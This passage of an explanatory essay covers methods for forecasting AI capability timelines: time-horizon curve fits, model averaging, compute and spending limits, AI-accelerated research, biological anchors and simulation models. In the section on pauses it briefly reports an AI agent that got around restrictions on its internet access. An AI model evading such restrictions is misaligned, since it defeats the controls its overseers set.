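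The fit is weaker support. The two-part model uses six parameters to describe the trend in 15 models and has an error of 204, worse than the simple sigmoid. A version with exponentials in place of the sigmoids had an error of 2,875. Yet setting that version's reasoning boost close to zero would have matched METR's curve almost exactly, with an error of about 340. The high error must therefore come from the different fitting method, so the sigmoid version's advantage over the exponential one is weak evidence about which kind of growth is happening. Ge and colleagues present their work as a plausible alternative and not a rebuttal, but the later conference version, *Position*, has the firmer subtitle *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

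Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* replies that every exponential levels off eventually, but rarely just when someone is analysing it. The post cites years of official forecasts that solar installations were about to stop accelerating, and shows that the next AI model after the sigmoid analysis was far above the projected curve.

METR's figures agree with that for the simple sigmoid. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after this curve's inflection point and had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the ceiling can't be much above four and a half hours, or about seven on METR's newer tasks. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours were already above that, although the wide interval around the estimate extends below it. The 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra would be more than five times the ceiling.

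The two-part model is harder to rule out, because its projections stay close to METR's exponential until July 2026. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is the first real test after that date, and the press figures show no plateau. They also suggest faster growth than METR's original pace. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 3 hours 34 minutes on the new tasks would have brought the horizon to only about 13 hours by September.

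Astral Codex Ten recommends that people who don't know what drives a trend use Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it already has. If a trend has lasted *T* years, the chance that it ends within the next *s* years is *s*/(*T* + *s*). A trend that began in 2019 is seven years old in 2026, so the chance that it ends within the next two years is 2/9, or 22%. The answer depends on what counts as the trend. The faster pace that began at the start of 2024 is only about two and a half years old by mid-2026, which raises the chance to 44%.

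### Testing and averaging the curves

Fitting error always favors flexible curves, because an extra parameter can't make the fit worse. A fairer test is out-of-sample comparison, such as Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts, which scores each curve on data not used to fit it. Errors should be measured in doublings, so that a miss by a factor of two counts equally at 4 minutes and at 40 hours.

A small example uses Lee's horizons for GPT-4, o1 and GPT-5 to predict the two later models.

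| Curve | Prediction for Claude Opus 4.6 (measured: 12 hours) | Prediction for GPT-6 Astra (reported: 40 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential fitted to all three | 5.2 hours | 13 hours |
| Exponential through o1 and GPT-5 | 9.3 hours | 35 hours |
| Accelerating curve through all three | 11.6 hours | 72 hours |

The accelerating curve, whose growth rate rises steadily, predicted Opus 4.6 almost exactly but was nearly a doubling too high for GPT-6 Astra. The exponential through the last two models was closer for GPT-6 Astra. All three predictions for Opus 4.6 fall within its interval, so that result alone can't rule out any of the curves. The curves were also chosen after the results were known, and a proper test would require publishing them and their predictions in advance.

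When testing doesn't show which curve is best, the forecaster can take a weighted average of the curves and update the weights as results come in. Each new weight is proportional to the old weight times the probability the curve gave to the result. Suppose the three curves in the example start with equal weights, and their errors are independent, normally distributed and typically one doubling in size. After both results, the exponential fitted to all three models has a weight of 7%, the recent exponential 53% and the accelerating curve 40%. The results make the long-run pace unlikely but barely distinguish between the other two curves. The recent exponential implies that horizons now double every 3.7 months, while the accelerating curve implies that they double every 2.5 months and are still speeding up.

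A forecaster combining these curves should average the probability of crossing the threshold by each date, because some curves never cross it and others go to infinity. For the ten-year threshold in the first table, a forecaster might give 30% to shortening doubling times, 40% to constant ones, 20% to lengthening ones and 10% to a ceiling below ten years. Ignoring all other uncertainty, the chance of crossing is 30% within two years, 70% within three and 90% within five, and it stays at 90% after that.

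Averaging makes it visible that the forecast depends on judgement, but doesn't remove that dependence. Moving 30 points of weight from the constant pace to the accelerating curve doubles the two-year probability to 60% without any new data. The forecaster should publish the weights and the date each curve gives by itself, so that readers who disagree with the weights can work out their own answer.

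## What reading one trend alone leaves out

The curves so far have only one explanatory variable, the date. But AI systems don't improve just because time passes, and the date when a curve crosses a threshold depends on the money, chips and researchers that go into AI development. Forecasters usually leave these inputs out by assuming "other things equal", which can mean at least three different things.

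### Three meanings of "other things equal"

A forecaster who says "all else equal" may mean that the inputs will keep growing as they have. For example, if companies have multiplied their training compute by five every year, the forecaster assumes they will do so again next year. An economist is more likely to mean that the other variables stay fixed, so that companies train their next models with today's chips, staff and budgets. The phrase can also mean that one named cause changes while everything else continues as before, as when compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving.

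If compute keeps growing, algorithms keep improving, and horizons double every 3.6 months, AI will go from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40-hour horizon to a horizon of one work year in 20 months. If compute stops growing but algorithms keep improving, the doubling time lengthens to 7.8 months, on the earlier estimate that algorithms supply 46% of the growth, and the same increase takes 44 months. If no input grows, researchers will still find improvements, but each will probably take longer to find than the last, so the existing trend can't be used to predict a date.

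Extending a trend nearly always means assuming that the inputs will keep growing. Every model on METR's time-horizon chart comes from a period of fast-rising spending, and nobody has measured time horizons over years when compute was flat. A forecaster who extends the line to 2030 is therefore also forecasting four more years of rising budgets.

### Compute, algorithms and research effort

A simple decomposition uses effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If a new method reaches the same capability with half the compute, *A* has doubled. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of a quantity, measured as the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies. Then

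*g*(horizon) = *γ* × (*g*(*C*) + *g*(*A*)), with *g*(*A*) = *ρ* × *g*(*R*).

*R* is research effort, which combines researchers, the compute they use for experiments and the AI agents that help them. *γ* is how strongly horizons respond to effective compute, and *ρ* is the return to research.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the growth of training compute at fivefold a year since 2020. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and the chip performance a dollar buys rises 1.49-fold a year. Multiplying these two rates gives about the same figure.

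Estimates of algorithmic progress vary much more. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly a three- to fourfold gain a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. The table applies that range to a 3.6-month doubling time and fivefold growth in compute.

| Algorithmic gain per year | Share of growth from compute | Doubling time if compute stops growing |
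|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 70% | 12.0 months |
| 3-fold | 59% | 8.9 months |
| 10-fold | 41% | 6.1 months |
| 50-fold | 29% | 5.1 months |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher estimate, but it measures how little compute later models need to match a capability that others have already reached. Developers can reduce that compute partly by training a small model on a larger one's output, which doesn't help whoever is in the lead.

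The estimates are so uncertain because few models have both a known training compute and a comparable capability score. In an extreme example from Epoch AI, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, that is a 5¹²-fold improvement in compute efficiency per year, or about 244 million times.

The two inputs also overlap. Epoch AI describes experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older one. At 10¹⁵ operations the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient, and at 30 times that scale it was 26 times as efficient. The extra gain came from using more compute, without any new invention. The last column of the table is probably too optimistic, because some of the algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

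Research effort is the hardest to measure. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year and AI chips 3.3-fold. They assume that total research effort triples each year. If algorithmic efficiency also triples, *ρ* is 1. They found no public data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research.

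### When the money runs out

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that the companies' guidance was $720–740 billion by the end of October. The table extends the 77% growth rate and compares the resulting spending with a world economy of about $111 trillion growing 3% a year.

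| Year | Spending by the four companies | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $0.7 trillion | 0.7% |
| 2028 | $2.3 trillion | 1.9% |
| 2030 | $7.1 trillion | 5.7% |
| 2033 | $39 trillion | 29% |
| 2036 | $219 trillion | 147% |

The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to power stations, so the assumption fails by 2033 at the latest unless AI has already transformed the economy. A forecaster can't defend the trend by assuming that transformation, because the trend is being used to predict it.

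Financing could fail much sooner. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays a Financial Times report, says the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon (the cash left after capital spending) fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) says the companies can no longer pay for the spending out of their own earnings, and that Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion from investors. They can still borrow and sell shares, and the spending has brought sales growth, with Google Cloud's revenue doubling in a year.

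LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America estimate of up to $1,163 billion for 2027, less than the $1,283 billion that 77% growth would require. If the estimate is right, the 77% pace will end next year. The bank may be counting more companies than these four, which would make the shortfall larger.

That wouldn't break the longer trend, because 2026 was an exceptional year. Wachter and Wachter (2026) show capital spending by five companies rising from $155 billion in 2022 to a forecast $755 billion in 2026, or 49% a year. At that rate, the four companies' $725 billion would reach $3.5 trillion in 2030, half the figure in the table. But Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) points out that exponential growth in inputs becomes exponentially harder to sustain, and a lower rate would only delay that difficulty.

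Growth in training compute also has limits. Training compute has been growing fivefold a year, while the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold. The largest training run therefore needs double the share of the world's AI chips each year. If it used 3% today, it would need nearly all of them in five years. Companies have also been making training runs about 1.4 times longer each year. Epoch AI expects runs to reach about nine months around 2027, after which extending them is no longer worthwhile. If runs stopped getting longer, compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. In a talk on AI in 2040, a speaker from Epoch AI expected growth to fall below fivefold within about two years and thought it probably already had.

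### How much a compute slowdown would delay

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out how slower compute growth would affect METR's time-horizon trend. They assume that algorithmic progress depends on the compute available for experiments and not on the supply of researchers, human or AI. Under this assumption, algorithmic progress slows along with growth in training compute, so if compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too.

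The researchers tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in training compute but hardly at all in method. Ten times the compute gave a horizon about 2.8 times as long, and a single slope fitted both families fairly well, with some levelling off at the top. This evidence is limited because the test covered only two families and many of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks.

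For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028. A one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029 at 50% success, and seven years late at 80% success. The delay is longer at the higher threshold because AI still has further to go when the slowdown starts. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth still cuts horizon growth by about 45%. Allowing for the levelling off matters far more, raising the delay to a one-week horizon from two years to seven.

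Horizons have since grown faster than their 2029 baseline implied, and faster growth shortens the delay caused by a slowdown. Suppose horizons double every 3.6 months from GPT-6 Astra's 40 hours until January 2028, and then grow a third as fast. AI reaches the one-month threshold in April 2027, before the slowdown starts. The one-year threshold moves from May 2028 to February 2029, and the ten-year threshold from May 2029 to February 2032. With a seven-month doubling time and the same slowdown, the one-year threshold would move by almost four years, from December 2029 to November 2033.

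The faster pace may be temporary. One explanation for it is that companies moved compute into reinforcement learning, which used very little at first. A company that spends 1 unit on reinforcement learning and 99 on the rest of training can raise the 1 to 50 while its total rises by only half. It can't repeat that increase, because reinforcement learning now takes a third of the budget and can't grow much faster than the total for long. On this account, horizons will go back to doubling about every seven months. Two years of doubling every 3.6 months would leave them about nine times as long as they would otherwise be, and that ratio would then stay the same.

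This explanation fits Epoch AI's observation that capabilities improved over a year in which training compute grew little. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests something similar for Claude Mythos Preview. Its price was about five times higher, so the model may be five times larger, and Anthropic can't keep making increases that large. Five times the compute would account for about one doubling of the horizon, based on the slope Whitfill and colleagues found. If the shift ends in 2027, the press figures for GPT-6 Astra wouldn't show a slowdown yet.

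### When AI speeds up its own development

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR predicted that compute limits would slow the trend somewhat, but that AI would speed it up by automating much of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours. GPT-6 Astra's reported time horizon of 40 hours is in that range.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether this feedback could sustain itself, so that progress would keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. In their model it does so when

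*ρ* × *ε* × 6.5 > 1,

where *ε* is the proportional rise in research effort from one extra ECI point. The 6.5 is the number of ECI points gained each time effective compute multiplies by 2.7, equivalent to 15 points for a tenfold increase. With *ρ* at 1, each ECI point has to raise research effort by at least 15%.

One estimate of the actual gain in engineers' productivity is about 9% per ECI point. It rests on a report by Anthropic's staff that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates a 1.6-fold gain, which would be only 3% per point. Because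 research also needs compute, Todd reckons that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2 times.

The 15% threshold is less certain than its distance from the 9% estimate suggests, because it assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year. If they improve tenfold, which is Epoch AI's best guess, *ρ* rises to 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But research effort may also be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. These data are not enough to show whether the loop is close to sustaining itself.

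Even a weaker feedback loop can bend a trend upward. At 9% a point and *ρ* of 1, a 1% rise in research effort eventually leads to a further rise of 0.56%, then 0.32%, and so on, for a total of 2.3%. At 3% a point, the total is 1.2%. According to Globaia, METR attributes about 80% of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI.

The acceleration might not last, because AI helps more with some parts of research than others. As in the earlier example of the 100-day project, the work that AI can't do eventually limits how fast research can go. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They also think acceleration is more likely to come first in tasks whose results are easy to check, such as most of METR's, so horizons could rise sharply while the economy grew at its old rate.

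### Pauses

A company can also slow down on purpose. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement-learning training for two weeks on models meant for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. In September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, the company again paused training of its most capable models. These decisions were about safety, so they are not evidence about whether the training methods had stopped working.

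A trend line alone doesn't show whether progress slowed because of a pause or a technical limit. Suppose the horizon doubles with each new model and models come out every 3.6 months, except that a pause delays the fourth by six months. A line fitted to the first five models gives a doubling time of 5.6 months, although development never ran at that pace. If there are no more pauses, using the fitted pace to predict when the horizon will reach a threshold five doublings beyond the last model gives a date ten months too late. The forecaster should remove the six months before fitting the line, then separately estimate how likely another pause is and how long it might last.

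The effect of a stop also depends on what stops. If a company delays only a release, its researchers can keep using the unreleased model, and the public record understates the frontier. If one company stops training while its rivals continue, the frontier may barely slow. Governments and local opponents can slow every company by blocking data-center construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite at least 20 American data-center projects cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 because of local opposition. Cancellations over the past three years total $85 billion, which is small compared with one year's capital spending.

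### The case for reading the trend alone

Despite these omissions, a long trend contains information that a causal model can easily miss. Since 2019, AI companies have changed their chips, training methods and sources of money. Some changes sped up progress and the gains from others ran out, but horizons kept growing roughly exponentially. Someone who modelled only the known limits would have predicted a slowdown at several points, because the next source of growth wasn't yet visible.

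Causal models also need numbers that nobody has measured well, and simulations with more inputs need more of them. Slight curvature in the results from two model families added five years to one of Whitfill and colleagues' delays, and changing the estimate of algorithmic progress halved the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' model. The technology-cost studies described earlier are another reason to expect only modest gains from causal models, since adding cumulative production to a time trend made forecasts only slightly more accurate.

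This defence is strongest when the inputs vary independently, so that one can make up for another. But the same money increasingly pays for AI's training chips, experiments, researchers and data. A funding shortage would slow all of them at once, and that has not happened since 2019.

Relying on one trend alone is reasonable for thresholds it reaches in 2027, because companies have already ordered or installed much of the compute involved. For later dates, the forecaster should say how fast compute has to grow for the trend to hold, and publish a second date that assumes slower growth.

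## Building a forecast from many models and scenarios

A forecaster who publishes one date for steady growth in compute and another for slower growth has built a small ensemble. To build a larger one, the forecaster can run a model thousands of times with different inputs and calculate the percentage of runs that cross the threshold by each date. The forecaster can also write out a few possible futures as stories, which show a spread of outcomes but often don't include probabilities.

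### Drawing the inputs at random

For a simulated ensemble, the forecaster gives every uncertain input a probability distribution. The computer draws one value from each distribution, runs the model to get a crossing date, and starts again with new draws. The probability of crossing by date *t* is then

*P*(*T* ≤ *t*) = (runs that cross by *t*) / (all runs).

The table has five invented draws, all starting from GPT-6 Astra's reported 40 hours in September 2026.

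| Doubling time | Threshold | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | One month | March 2027 |
| 7 months | One month | November 2027 |
| 3.6 months | One year | May 2028 |
| 5 months | One year | January 2029 |
| 4 months | Three years | February 2029 |

Three of the five runs cross their thresholds by the end of 2028, so the forecast is 60%. With 10,000 draws, the random error in that figure would be about half a percentage point. More draws reduce this error but don't improve the distributions, which the forecaster has to choose. A forecaster who draws three-year thresholds more often gets a lower percentage from the same data.

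The inputs may also be correlated. Someone who thinks doubling times look short because METR's tasks are too tidy should usually pair short doubling times with high thresholds. Sampling the two independently would produce too many very early and very late dates.

### Biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's biological-anchors report, circulated as a draft in 2020, is an ensemble built around one quantity, the compute needed to train transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky (2021) sums up her question as how much it would cost to train an AI model the size of a human brain on the hardest tasks people do, and when that would be cheap enough for someone to try.

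Cotra estimated the required computation in six ways. The lifetime anchor assumes that a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to learn what an adult knows, for a total of 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor counts the computation in all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ operations. Three neural-network anchors start from a model of roughly brain size and estimate the computation needed to train it from how training computation grows with model size in machine learning. They differ in how long the model must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The genome anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

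Cotra gave 5% weight to the lifetime anchor, 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors, and 20%, 30% and 15% to the neural-network anchors with short, medium and long feedback times. The last 10% covered the possibility that all six were too low. She then projected how fast better algorithms would reduce the computation required, how fast chips would get cheaper and how much somebody would be willing to spend. The probability of transformative AI by a given year was the weighted share of requirements that somebody could afford to meet by then. The median was about 2050. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

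The lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude. Cotra assumed that the amount of training a developer can afford, counting algorithmic gains, would grow roughly tenfold every two and a half years after 2025. At that rate, closing the gap takes 42 years. With Epoch AI's figure of fivefold yearly growth in training compute and a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, it takes about 14 years. Fast growth therefore makes the choice of anchor matter less, as it does with the choice of threshold for time horizons.

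### Yudkowsky's objection and Karnofsky's answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation in different ways, so we can't estimate how much an AI system needs from how much a brain uses. Knowing how much energy a horse uses would not have let someone in 1850 predict when cars would arrive. He also argued that the compute requirement depends on what researchers know. A good enough idea could bring it far below every anchor, and without the right ideas even a vast amount of compute might not be enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that Hans Moravec had used the brain's computing power in 1988 to predict human-level AI by 2010. Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 30 years away, a common distance for AI forecasts.

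Karnofsky had answered sceptics of this kind about two weeks earlier. The anchors assume that brute trial and error will produce transformative AI and that compute is the only major obstacle. He conceded that the first assumption was almost certainly wrong and the second probably wrong. He used the anchors only to bound the date, unlike climate models, which try to include every major factor and arrive at a best guess. On Cotra's projections, developers could by 2060 afford arguably the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, with models ten times the size of a brain. He would therefore be mildly surprised if transformative AI had not arrived by then, which he translated into a 50% probability that it would.

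Karnofsky said he could also sympathize with probabilities of 10% to 50% for transformative AI by 2036, 25% to 75% by 2060, and a third to about 80 or 90% by 2100. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that 2036 deserved a higher probability, because there were several routes to transformative AI and a sceptic needed all of them to fail. Karnofsky replied that someone could have made the same argument in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo answered that in 2006 the only route had been an unprecedented breakthrough, whereas by 2021 there were language models, known scaling laws and networks approaching the size of a brain.

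Karnofsky's defence works better for the late dates than for the early ones. If compute becomes plentiful by every estimate, a shortage of it is no longer a reason to expect delay, whether or not the brain is a good guide to how much AI needs. Yudkowsky's objection applies more to Karnofsky's 50% ceiling for 2036, which partly assumes that AI may need the large training runs the anchors describe. All the percentages are Karnofsky's judgement after reading Cotra's model, not outputs of the model.

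### Adding AI's help with research

Cotra's model does not include AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in a model he published in 2023. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he took the training requirement from the biological anchors and split research on software and chips into many tasks. In his model, AI can do 20% of these tasks at one level of effective compute and all of them at a higher level. As AI takes over more tasks, research effort rises and software becomes more efficient. That raises effective compute, which lets AI take over still more tasks.

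The most important new input is the distance between the 20% and 100% levels. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000. If effective compute grew fifteenfold a year, AI would cover that distance in 3.4 years even without the feedback.

The model predicted artificial general intelligence in 2040 with Davidson's settings. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected, and AI Futures Project says that updating those inputs brings the median to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related Epoch AI model that also includes the wider economy, predicts 2034.

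The AI Futures Model keeps the feedback but uses METR's time horizon as its reference point instead of the brain. The forecaster guesses how long a horizon an automated coder would need, extends METR's trend to that length, and estimates the corresponding effective compute. The other inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and staff. At each step, the model calculates how much AI adds to coding and how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments, a skill the forecasters call research taste. It uses these to calculate the pace of software progress, and then the next value of effective compute.

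The first stage ends with the automated coder. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which matches the best human researcher's taste and makes human researchers obsolete. The third ends with superintelligence. By then a shortage of compute for experiments limits what extra coding can achieve, so the pace depends mainly on how fast research taste improves. In 38% of the runs with Eli Lifland's inputs, better taste alone makes each doubling of AI's boost to research faster than the last. At his median inputs, taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before.

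The forecast date for the automated coder depends heavily on the shape of the time-horizon curve. When Kokotajlo replaced his accelerating curve with an exponential in December 2025, the date moved back five years, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, which fits the recent trend better, even the exponential gave 2030. Small differences in the doubling time matter less. AI Futures Project reports that raising Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to Lifland's 4.5 moved his median from June to October 2028.

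Changing a model's structure can shift its forecast as much as changing its inputs. At Lifland's median settings, the model behind *AI 2027* put a superhuman coder in January 2027, and the new one puts it in December 2031. About two of those five years come from new estimates of the inputs, and the other three from changes in how the model represents research. The old model overestimated how much early AI would speed up progress, partly because of the bug that titotal's critique exposed, and it left out the compute that experiments need. Drawing its inputs at random could not have revealed these errors, because every run contained them. The new model gives only a 9% chance of a superhuman coder by the old model's median date.

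### The forecasts of 2026

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts several times over the following year. The table gives the median dates for an automated coder after the forecasters adjusted the model's results using their own judgement.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

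AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change to METR's new task set, strong results from new models, and shorter estimates of the current doubling time, which both men had previously put at 5.5 months. Kokotajlo's lower horizon requirement also contributed.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways to locate the automated coder. One uses the revenue of the leading AI company, which has grown about tenfold for every 15 ECI points. The other, which they prefer, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they assume that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, doubles (after subtracting 1) every *D* months and has to reach *U*, the wait is

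*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a requirement of 20. These imply 4.25 doublings, which would take 21 months and put the forecast at May 2028.

Current uplift is the hardest of these inputs to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought the result was too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. In an Anthropic staff survey of April 2026, the average answer was 4. The formula gives May 2029 for an uplift of 1.2 and September 2027 for an uplift of 4.

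With Kokotajlo's inputs, the horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. This agreement deserves only modest weight because he chose the inputs to all three methods, and AI Futures Project acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards what they already believed. They mostly avoided looking at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's output before he set his own uplift inputs.

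The published ranges are also wider than the shared method might suggest. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% range for the automated coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead's median was January 2029, and his range extended to 2050. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for AI that outperforms top experts were no closer to each other than before, even though the date was approaching. Both forecasters found this worrying.

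All of these dates reflect sensible adjustments that the forecasters made to their simulation results. In December, Lifland moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found and for shortages of training data. Halstead thought his model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was overconfident and cut it to 60%.

Since August, the forecasts have also assumed that development goes as fast as technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. To get the actual probability, a reader has to account for the chance of a slowdown. If a forecaster sees a 50% chance of the automated coder arriving by some date under this assumption, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to rule that out, the overall probability is 30%.

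### METR's eight-parameter model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Thomas Kwa, uses eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. Kwa left out time horizons because he thought they were too poorly defined to show whether growth is accelerating. He found that changing the setting for that acceleration in the AI Futures Model could move its forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

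His model has two equations:

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

log(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *v* × (ln(*C* × *S*) − ln *E*).

*S* is the efficiency of AI software, *C* is compute, *L* is human labor and *f* is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, which multiplies their effective labor by 1/(1 − *f*). *α* and *ζ* are the returns to labor and compute, and a higher *β* means improvements get harder to find more quickly. In the second equation, *E* is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* is how fast the share rises as effective compute grows.

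The second equation allows a rough forecast by hand. Kwa assumed that AI could do 25 to 50% of the tasks in January 2026. Going from the midpoint, 37.5%, to 99% adds 5.1 to the log-odds. He put 1/*v* between 1.5 and 4.2, and at the midpoint of 2.85 the logarithm of effective compute has to rise by 14.6. If compute grows 2.6-fold a year and software efficiency fivefold, that logarithm rises by 2.56 a year, so AI would reach 99% in September 2031. With 1/*v* at 1.5 the date is January 2029, and at 4.2 it is May 2034.

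The full simulation also includes AI's contribution to research, improvements that get harder to find, and slower growth in compute after 2029. Its median date is 2032. The date depends most on *v* and *β*. Changing the relative importance of labor and compute has little effect because both grow quickly. Kwa deliberately made the model conservative in several ways. For example, research never becomes fully automated, and a task that AI does quickly can't make up for one that it can't do.

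After trying variations on this model and the larger one, Kwa concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. The variations share many assumptions, so they don't support a claim that strong. He spent about 15 hours on the work and describes the inputs as educated guesses. He also couldn't test the model on earlier years, because AI did very little AI research before 2025.

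### Weighting models and updating the weights

A forecaster can average whole models in the same way as the curves discussed earlier. Suppose the weights are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the models put the chance of crossing a threshold by 2028 at 0.8, 0.3 and 0. The combined forecast is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.49.

Suppose the first model gave a new measurement a probability of 0.5, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1. As with the curves, each model's new weight is its old weight times the probability it gave the measurement, divided by the sum of these products, which is 0.33.

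| Model | Old weight | Probability of the measurement | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

If each model's forecast stays the same, the combined probability rises from 49% to 66%. The measurement would usually change those forecasts too.

Forecasters can easily count the same evidence more than once. Suppose one new AI system does well on three similar benchmarks, and the forecaster treats the results as three independent measurements with the probabilities above. The first model's weight goes to 96% and the combined forecast to 78%. If the three results mostly reflect the same underlying ability, the combined forecast should be much nearer 66%.

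In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues applied a stricter version of this rule to the AI Futures Model. They inferred from METR's findings on Anthropic (a roughly doubled pace, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI) that AI alone had raised the pace 1.7-fold. They kept the simulated paths that matched that figure and discarded the rest, which amounts to giving the observation a probability of one on the paths they kept and zero on the others.

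Before the filtering, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had put a 50% chance on a superhuman AI researcher arriving before 2029. In the paths that remained after filtering, the median arrival date was February 2027. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold effect in May 2026, the dates moved later, because this meant AI's contribution had to have grown more slowly. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. All six forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody substantially slows development. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

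Even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the August forecasts, had given less than a 4% chance to an effect as large as 1.7-fold in November. Filtering 10,000 runs to match that result would leave fewer than 400. A result that surprising is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of a serious structural error at 10%, and the chance of such an acceleration at 30% if there were an error and 4% if there were not. After the observation, the chance of an error is about 45%. Filtering can't fix such an error, because it can only select from paths the model has already produced. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

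The observation is also uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true acceleration anywhere from 1.3-fold to threefold. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a narrower 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the part of the estimate that comes from benchmark scores. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A filter based on this estimate should therefore keep a wide range of paths and give more weight to those near the middle. The February 2027 median is better read as what the model implies if METR's central estimate is right.

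### Scenarios written as stories

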